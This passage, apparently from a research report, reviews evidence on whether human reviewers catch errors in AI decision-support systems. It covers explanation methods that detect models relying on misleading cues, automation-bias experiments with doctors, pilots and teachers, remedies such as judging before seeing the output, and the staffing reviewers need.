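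### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

Engineers could inspect explanations before launch, when they have more time than a clinician on a ward. Adebayo and colleagues built models with known faults to test whether such inspection would reveal a wrong feature. In one experiment, models estimated the stage of a child's bone development from a hand X-ray. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training image in the pre-puberty group, so a model could identify that group from the tag alone. They trained other models on images with stripes or a blurred background.

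The researchers tested whether a model relied on the tag by adding it to images that the model had placed in other groups. They called the model faulty if more than 85 percent of these images switched to "pre-puberty", and sound if each of the cues caused fewer than 10 percent to switch.

The researchers then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Heatmaps from the faulty bone-age models scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on tagged images, depending on the method. Heatmaps from sound models, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same images. So an engineer who sees the tag highlighted can't be sure that the model uses it. When the cue was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

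Concept scores instead measure how sensitive the output is to a concept, which the user defines by collecting examples, such as images with a hospital tag. The scores detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but missed the blur. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, faulty and sound models looked much the same, so someone who didn't think to test the tag would find nothing wrong.

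The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some got a warning about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
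| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw heatmaps or concept scores without a warning were less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but they did not reject it. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. An explanation can therefore help confirm a suspected fault, but it is a poor way to discover one that nobody has thought of.

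*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some of these methods may reveal unsuspected cues. But it evaluates the methods themselves, and a reviewer would still have to notice the cue in the explanation and understand it.

### Letting experts change the model

Explanations are more useful when an expert can act on them before launch. In a readable model, developers can change a weight that a doctor objects to, such as the one for asthma. The correction applies to every later patient, whereas a reviewer would have to spot the error in each case. The developers should still check the model afterwards, because another input that indicates asthma, such as a prescription for an inhaler, may cause the same error.

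Experts can also help repair an opaque model if they can name the feature it may be wrongly using. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a clinician who worried that a model for detecting collapsed lungs might be recognising chest tubes instead. The clinician asked an AI coding agent to reduce this dependence. The training images had no labels for chest tubes, so the agent proposed training a separate tube detector on a small public dataset. The resulting collapsed-lung model depended much less on the tubes.

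The clinician did not need a heatmap to suspect the drain. Knowing how hospitals treat collapsed lungs was enough.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations can also help during review if they make the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting the answer right. Suppose a case takes five minutes to decide unaided. A reviewer who needs four minutes to check the explanation saves little by using it and may just accept the output, but one who needs only 30 seconds has much more reason to check.

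The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. They accepted fewer still when the explanations were easier to understand or when correct answers earned more money. Earlier experiments may have found no benefit because checking their explanations took about as much effort as doing the task.

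A proposed route through a maze is easy to check, because anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. A feature score doesn't let a doctor check a medical prediction in the same way. A doctor who sees that asthma lowered the predicted risk learns something about the model, but still has to assess the patient. The explanation saves effort only if it quickly leads the doctor to evidence about that patient.

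*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations designed for this purpose. In the study, 56 medical students and doctors looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays, with AI advice that was right for 18 images and wrong for six. Half the participants could open a card describing where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card gave no heatmap, confidence figure or extra diagnosis.

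| When the advice was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Glances between the advice and the X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The increase in checking was statistically significant, but Han and colleagues do not treat the higher detection rate as evidence of better diagnosis. Even with the card available, participants accepted more than 40 percent of the wrong advice. The researchers also created the errors by reversing correct advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors caused by a wrong feature.

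Experience may affect how people use an explanation. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), senior clinicians went back to the patient data to test the model's logic, while junior ones relied more on its summary. But the screen recordings covered only nine senior and three junior clinicians.

### Comparing explanation formats in 2026

Language models can present the same advice in many forms. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked unaided. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

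| Format | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. The 5.0-point and 2.5-point gains could be due to chance.)

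Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch the model's errors. The comparison with the list of five supports this, and the researchers suggest that a long list can look complete and discourage people from thinking of anything else. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Some of the advantage over the plain diagnosis probably came from the model being right more often when it reasoned step by step.

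The researchers adjusted for the correctness of the output in two ways and got mixed results. A statistical model that controlled for it still favoured step-by-step reasoning. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, but this excluded the cases where help made the most difference.

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 physicians diagnose lung conditions using AI explanations in four formats: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text. The format made no significant difference to accuracy. Physicians were right 95.5 percent of the time even when the AI was less reliable, so no format could have improved accuracy much. They trusted and liked highlighted text the most, found decision trees the least demanding and took longest with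 flowcharts. A hospital that chose a format based on a satisfaction survey would therefore pick highlighted text without evidence that it improves decisions.

Some favourable studies did not test whether people could catch a wrong output. In 2024, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a benefit from explanations but used only cases with correct advice. Such a study can show fewer false overrides, but it cannot measure the detection rate. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a more informative experiment, which included wrong recommendations and found that explanations improved clinicians' overall performance. Overall performance combined accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice, so an organisation would want to see the two rates separately.

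### What to put on the reviewer's screen

The original record should appear beside the output, open at the relevant place. In seconds, a doctor can check "low oxygen" against the actual readings, and a caseworker can check "earlier report of neglect" against the report itself. Access to the original records probably helped the Allegheny workers make up for faulty scores. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues generally for putting verification ahead of explanation, partly because some experiments found that explanations made people worse at detecting errors.

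The screen should also identify inputs that are missing or out of date. Software often replaces a missing value with a zero or an average, and a reviewer who sees only the final score cannot tell that this has happened. A nurse who reads "oxygen level missing, average used" or "blood pressure taken nine hours ago" knows what to measure. If an essential input is missing, the software should give no score.

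An input can also be present but unsuitable. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on the operator, though five patients are too few for a precise estimate. The review recommends checking the quality of each scan and having the software withhold a result when it cannot handle the input.

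Reviewers also need to know where the developers validated the model, in terms specific enough to apply to the case. A note such as "Tested at two city hospitals with intensive care units, not tested at this site" gives a doctor at a rural clinic reason to be careful with asthmatics, while "Validated on 50,000 patients" doesn't help. The same note could list known errors. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said they gradually learned where their tool tended to go wrong and rechecked those findings. A written list would let new staff start with that knowledge.

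### Searching many cases at once

Specialists with access to thousands of cases are better able than a reviewer to detect when an algorithm uses the wrong features. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests sorting past cases into correct and incorrect predictions and comparing which inputs contributed most in each group. If most of a hospital's false alarms come from the same scanner, for example, the team has reason to investigate. A reviewer who sees three of those alarms in a month would probably not notice the pattern.

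The most informative cases have the suspect cue but not the usual outcome. *UNMASK* (2026) uses such cases to screen models that classify text, and the same method works for images. Suppose a hospital has 200 X-rays that show a chest drain but no collapsed lung, because treatment has already worked. The model wrongly reports a collapsed lung in 70 of them, or 35 percent. Among 2,000 X-rays with neither a drain nor a collapsed lung, it makes the same error in 100, or 5 percent. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so it is worth checking whether the model relies on the drain.

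It is still not proof, since patients with drains may differ in other ways. The next step is to change only the cue and run the model again. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) did this with sounds that had occurred together in training. Models trained on birds with wind in the background did worse when the researchers removed the wind. Models trained on dogs with a clock in the background did about equally well without the clock, so models do not always learn the misleading patterns in their training data.

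For the X-rays, the team could digitally erase the drains and count how many outputs change. If many do, the developers should retrain the model. Until they finish, the hospital can send every X-ray with a drain to a radiologist who reads it without the model's output.

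## Why reviewers over-trust outputs and what reduces it

Reviewers sometimes accept a wrong output when the evidence against it is on the same screen. In Jabbour's trial, clinicians followed biased models even when a heatmap highlighted the wrong part of the body. This automation bias has several causes. Reviewers may look for less evidence, stay close to the first answer they see, pay less attention because errors are rare, or lose confidence in their own judgment. A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. The best-known remedy, asking reviewers for their judgment before they see the output, has had disappointing results in recent experiments.

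### Flight simulators in the 1990s

Psychologists first studied the problem in aviation, where computers were taking over tasks such as navigating and diagnosing faults. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on pilots in simulated flights that gave them opportunities for omission and commission errors. It attributed both to pilots using the computer's cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information.

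Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the computer more often and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots also feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. A reviewer's sincere memory of checking the evidence is therefore weak proof that they did so.

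In a laboratory experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) gave half of their participants a computer that monitored a simulated aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 students, and that the researchers told both groups the ordinary instruments were 100 percent reliable. Students with the computer could therefore have caught its mistakes by checking the instruments, but they did worse than students who had only the instruments.

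A related report for NASA, *Automation*, compares how people handled the same events with and without an aid. The aid caused omission errors that people without it did not make, so general carelessness can't explain them. It also made people slightly better at handling events where it worked properly. An organisation that looked only at those events would conclude that the aid was a success.

These were simple systems, but the problem persists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

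### Four ways to accept a wrong answer

Reviewers may look for less evidence because looking takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking took little effort. So a screen with a one-click "accept" button and a long form for overrides will lead staff to accept more suggestions, whatever they think of the algorithm.

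Anchoring is the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust it too little. It may partly explain the results of a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

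| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital could not have told from ordinary cases which radiologists would catch the errors. But we can't tell from these results how much was anchoring and how much was trust, since the radiologists had just seen the software get ten cases right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a clearer measure of automation bias, which is how often people who first answered correctly switch to a wrong output after seeing it. Because they answered correctly before seeing any output, neither anchoring nor lack of skill can explain the switch.

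Reviewers' attention can fade when errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe this as the prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare, such as fraud or a medical abnormality, miss a larger share of it. A good algorithm makes few errors, so its reviewers are also searching for something rare.

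Some of this caution about overriding is reasonable. Suppose a doctor notices a sign that is ten times as common when the algorithm is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the algorithm is wrong in this case are

odds before seeing the sign × 10

Suppose a reviewer sees a sign that is ten times as likely when the algorithm is wrong as when it is right. If the algorithm errs in 10 percent of cases, the sign raises the odds of an error from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53 percent, and an override makes sense. If it errs in 1 percent of cases, the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or 9 percent, and an override would usually be a mistake. Reviewers of a better algorithm should therefore need stronger evidence before they override it. But they may stop looking for the sign at all, or rely on a good average error rate at a site where the algorithm is failing.

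Reviewers can also lose confidence in themselves. According to 1992 research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions*, people tend to follow a machine when they trust it more than their own judgment. A reviewer may therefore defer to an algorithm more even if their trust in it stays the same or falls.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from over-reliance, a behavior. Someone who has little trust in an output may still accept it to save time, so surveys of trust can miss over-reliance.

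| Cause | Possible sign in an organisation's records | Remedy for that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Less searching | Reviewers rarely open the original file | Quicker access to the evidence |
| Anchoring | Estimates cluster near the algorithm's figure | Reviewer's judgment before the output |
| Fading attention | Detection rate falls over a long run of correct outputs | Warnings on doubtful cases |
| Lost confidence | Reviewers change right answers to match the output | Information on how often each party is right |

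### Wrong advice for trained doctors

Training does not always stop people from following bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional sources, or both.

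Half the physicians got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately introduced errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
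| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in the reasoning score was 14 percentage points. The physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of each group did. If the errors did not lower scores in the three unaltered cases, physicians who received them must have averaged about 62 percent in the three altered ones.

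The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show that the course was useless. It also had no group without advice, so physicians might have scored 62 percent on those cases by themselves and only missed the benefit of good advice. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice does more harm than that. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

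In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that it shows the effect of misinformation in general. A doctor who reads a colleague's mistaken note may be misled in the same way. An experiment can show that people are especially deferential to machines only if it gives some participants the same errors from a human source.

### The same wrong mark from a person or a machine

In an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) showed each teacher a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and said that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of the five answers right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had only one right and deserved 2. The screen listed which answers were right, so teachers could work out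 the fair mark with simple arithmetic.

| Average distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one | Mark from a colleague | Mark from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected unfairly harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI. After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the error on these marks by 0.3 points, or 22 percent. It had no significant effect on the error for lenient marks.

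The results largely support the objection to the Qazi trial, because most of the error occurred whether the mark was labelled as an AI's or a colleague's. Even with the correct answers listed in front of them, teachers left a harsh mark attributed to a colleague 1.4 points from the fair one. Warning staff about AI would not fix that error. But the label did matter for harsh marks, so the objection doesn't explain everything.

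The effect appeared even though the teachers were wary of AI. When asked whether they would let AI grade, they averaged −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger than 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though it is uncertain whether these groups differ from other teachers. Employers should at least not assume that their most technically confident staff will make the best reviewers.

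If benefits officers behaved like these teachers, they would be more likely to miss a wrong refusal by an algorithm than one by a colleague. But the experiment covered only one exercise per teacher, and grading differs from benefits work in many ways.

### Doctors who kept believing a false label

Reviewers might learn to distrust a faulty algorithm if they saw what happened after each decision. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with an invented disease and drug. Doctors saw 60 fictitious patients in random order. An AI system had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

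The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, doctors rated from 0 to 100 how well the drug worked for each type of patient.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct answer |
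|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 70 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 68 | 47 | 0 for both |

The doctors' choices helped to hide the error. In the second experiment, an average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 patients labeled "high", and about 16 of those recovered. The doctor treated 11 of the 30 labeled "low", and about 8 recovered. Anyone who counts recoveries after treatment will see twice as many in the "high" group and may take this as confirmation of the labels. To discover the error, the doctor had to compare recovery rates and notice that untreated patients recovered just as often.

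Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors may have behaved sensibly. They knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them whether the classification had been validated, and doctors are trained to follow established systems unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a good defence of their early treatment decisions but a weaker one of their final ratings, because by then each doctor had seen 60 outcomes.

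The result may have little to do with AI as such. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern in anonymous internet users, without describing the classification as AI-generated. In the first experiment with doctors, neither their attitudes to AI nor how reliable they found the classification significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

Real reviewers may not correct a false belief just by seeing outcomes, particularly if their own decisions determine which outcomes they see. A summary comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients would make the error easier to spot, although the experiments did not test one.

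### Asking for the reviewer's judgment first

Cognitive forcing is a procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves. In the most common version, the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the algorithm's output, then makes a final decision. Other versions make the reviewer wait for the output or ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To trust or to think* (2021) that such procedures can reduce over-reliance on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same research for the finding that people who are less inclined to effortful thinking are more likely to over-rely.

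Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's output addresses anchoring directly, because they can't anchor on an answer they haven't seen. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested the order of presentation with 623 lay people, who judged whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians, who named skin diseases from photographs. Everyone saw 12 images and answered twice for each. Half gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and answered again. The other half saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden.

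Showing the AI's answer first made no significant difference to final accuracy among lay people or physicians, but it may have changed how they reached their answers. The researchers called participants deferential if they got wrong every image that the AI got wrong. Showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, in those who also saw a language model's explanation. That rise amounts to three or four people, since the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each.

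The measure is rough because each lay person saw only two images on which the AI was wrong, and someone who ignored the AI could easily get both wrong. This is even more likely for the physicians, whose first diagnosis, made without help, was correct only 11.5 percent of the time. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* concludes from the study that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. These numbers support that conclusion only weakly, though it may be true.

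The study also found that wrong AI answers hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, and medical students did defer more than physicians on the same task. But the low starting point matters here too, because physicians who would have got nearly all the images wrong anyway had little accuracy to lose.

Lay people had more to lose, and a fluent explanation made their losses larger.

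| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The AI was right on 10 of every 12 images, so the explanation improved accuracy overall. If people responded the same way at a site where the AI was right only half the time, the explanation would lower their accuracy by about 4 points. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the users who deferred most to the AI were also the least accurate without help. Following the AI was often the better choice for them, at least while it was working well.

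### Heart sounds and a failing algorithm

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with an algorithm that broke down during the experiment (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, November 2026). The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and could then revise both after seeing the recommendation.

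The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that 90 percent were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and none in the last.

| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendations correct | 90% | 0% |
| Participants' final answers correct | 81% | 58% |
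| Those who saw the AI first | | 65% |
| Those who judged first | | 52% |

From the second block on, participants did better than the AI but worse than people without it. The comparison used the first answers of the group that judged before seeing the AI's recommendations. Those answers did not become less accurate as the AI got worse, so participants could still hear murmurs but gave up right answers after seeing wrong recommendations.

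Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned on their own that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

The stated accuracy of 96 percent may have made over-trust worse. In the earlier example, a sign was ten times as common when the algorithm was wrong. A participant who sees that sign and believes the AI errs in 4 percent of cases would calculate a 29 percent chance that it is wrong this time, and follow it. In the third block the AI erred in half the cases, so the same sign would have meant a 91 percent chance. A reviewer who knows only the algorithm's national accuracy would underestimate the chance of error in the same way at a site where the algorithm is failing.

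Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI. Participants in the group that judged first lost confidence in their first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before.

The last block was especially bad for confidence. The AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so its answer contradicted every correct first answer and matched every incorrect one. Anyone who switched to the AI's answer went from right to wrong. This might explain why the group that judged first did worse, since its members had just committed to an answer and then repeatedly saw the AI's answer contradict it when they were right.

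We interpret that difference cautiously. Over a third of the participants (18 of 48) were final-year medical students. The last block also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong, so the researchers can't tell whether the mismatch or the AI's errors produced the result. By our calculation from the published averages and spreads, the 13-point gap in the last block, taken alone, could be due to chance, although the overall pattern across the four blocks was statistically significant.

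The safer conclusion is that judging first did not help, because the two groups were about equally accurate on average across all four blocks. The experiment left out most of what a doctor would normally know, such as the patient's appearance and vital signs. A doctor who could see that the patient was breathless might have been less likely to give up a correct answer because of the AI. The AI also got worse much faster than most real systems would.

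Judging first may still be worth the extra time for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues note that it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the output.

### A warning beside the advice

Another approach is to tell reviewers which recommendations deserve suspicion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians had all been trained in AI, for at least 10 hours according to the entry conditions listed by ClinicalTrialsFinder. They worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases.

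Half the physicians also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. The other was an accuracy rating for the recommendation in front of them, shown as a number and a traffic light. This rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small or large. Because everyone in the treatment group saw both cues, the trial can't show which one helped. The Schlicker experiment suggests that a general accuracy figure is the less useful of the two, since a high figure did not alert participants when the AI failed.

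The traffic light reminds reviewers to think and also shows them how three other models rated the recommendation. This should work well for errors that researchers have inserted into an otherwise good answer, because the other models are unlikely to make the same mistake. Natural errors are harder to catch because language models tend to go wrong on the same cases, as Shi and colleagues found. If a case misleads both ChatGPT and the models rating its answer, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than no light.

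A misleading pattern in medical records is a likely source of such shared errors. If three models have all learned that asthmatics rarely die of pneumonia, none of them will flag the error when a fourth recommends sending an asthmatic with pneumonia home.

### Reviewers who trust too little

Anything that makes reviewers more suspicious can also make them reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that about 75 percent of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Experienced reviewers catch more wrong recommendations, but this may be partly because they pay less attention to recommendations in general, in which case they will also override more of the right ones.

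In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, 90 percent of the AI's recommendations were right, but only 81 percent of the participants' final answers were. Accepting wrong recommendations can explain at most 10 of the 19 percentage points of error, so participants must have rejected right recommendations in at least 9 percent of cases. The same people later accepted many wrong recommendations.

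Overconfidence is one reason reviewers reject good advice. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own information (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*). Suppose a fact-checker's own reading puts the odds that a claim is true at 3:1, while independent evidence from the AI favors its being false by 9:1. The combined odds are 3:9, or a 25 percent chance that the claim is true. If the fact-checker overestimates the strength of their own evidence and uses 12:1 instead, the combined odds become 12:9, or a 57 percent chance, and they approve the claim.

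Agarwal and colleagues also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The same person can therefore check less and still give too much weight to their own hasty first impression. Telling that person to trust the AI less would fix neither problem.

### Choosing a remedy for the people and the task

Each of these experiments supports a remedy, or fails to, only for certain people doing a certain task.

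| Remedy | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case warning plus benchmark figure | AI-trained physicians, written cases | Better reasoning scores |
| Judgment before output | Physicians and final-year students, heart sounds | No overall benefit |
| Judgment before output | Physicians and lay people, skin photographs | Same final accuracy, perhaps less deference |
| Immediate outcome feedback | Physicians, invented drug | False belief persisted |
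| Telling people they are accountable | Pilots, flight simulator | No significant effect |

The evidence for the warning is the strongest so far, but it comes from a single trial with artificial errors. A hospital that adopts one should base it on something the recommending model doesn't use, such as a laboratory result that arrived later or a rule written by doctors.

Judging a case before seeing the algorithm's output makes most sense for reviewers who are already good at the task, because the output could sway them from right answers. A radiologist who is right 90 percent of the time unaided gains from an independent look, while a trainee who is right 60 percent of the time may do better by following a sound algorithm and studying the disagreements. The organisation should record each reviewer's answers from before and after seeing the output, so it can check whether the output helps.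 If seeing it led doctors to change 30 right answers to wrong ones and 10 wrong answers to right ones, the hospital would have made 20 fewer errors by not showing it.

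## Giving reviewers the time and authority to disagree

A reviewer who rightly doubts a recommendation may still approve it. If 200 cases are waiting and an override takes ten minutes of paperwork, approval is the easy choice, and a better interface or more training won't change that. The employer decides how much time reviewers have, how much work an override takes, and what happens to someone whose override turns out to be wrong.

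### Four conditions and how to check them

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to define when a person overseeing an AI system can reduce its risks. It concludes that the person must meet four conditions, and an organisation can look for evidence of each.

| Condition | Meaning | A possible check |
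|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the outcome | Trace 20 past overrides and count how many changed what happened |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to see a risk and how to avert it | Ask reviewers to explain recent decisions from the original record |
| Self-control | The person can pay attention, decide and follow through | Compare time per case and override rates early and late in a shift |
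| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | List what targets and appraisals reward |

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence. Their examples include a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. An override box that the payments department never reads would be another. Time pressure can also take away a real power to override, if the person has only a moment to use it.

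Fitting intentions depend on the reviewer's job as well as character. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite candidates who appear weaker, the manager has a reason not to correct it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

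The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough in a given job. A reviewer could pass every check in the table and still miss most errors. Failing a check is more informative than passing, because a reviewer whose overrides never take effect can't protect anyone from the algorithm's errors.

### How many reviewers the work needs

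Lack of time is the easiest problem to predict, because an employer can calculate it before launch:

reviewers on duty = (cases per day × minutes per case) / minutes each reviewer has for cases per day

Suppose a benefits office has to review 600 recommendations a day. Opening the file and checking the facts takes six minutes per case. After breaks and meetings, each reviewer has six hours, or 360 minutes, a day for cases. The office therefore needs 600 × 6 / 360, or 10, reviewers on duty.

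That figure is correct only if disagreeing takes no longer than agreeing. If reviewers override 10 percent of the recommendations and each override takes another 12 minutes to document, the office needs two more reviewers. If leave, illness and training keep staff away on a fifth of working days, it has to employ 15 people to have 12 on duty.

Now suppose it employs only 10, so that eight are on duty and can properly review 400 cases a day. If they keep to that standard, the backlog grows by 200 cases a day, and after 20 working days a new case waits two weeks for review.

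If a short-staffed office receives 600 cases a day and forbids a backlog, its reviewers may review 400 properly and click "accept" on the other 200. If the algorithm makes 60 errors a day and careful reviewers catch 60 percent of them, a fully staffed team would correct 36 errors and the short-staffed team about 24, though both would log 600 human decisions.

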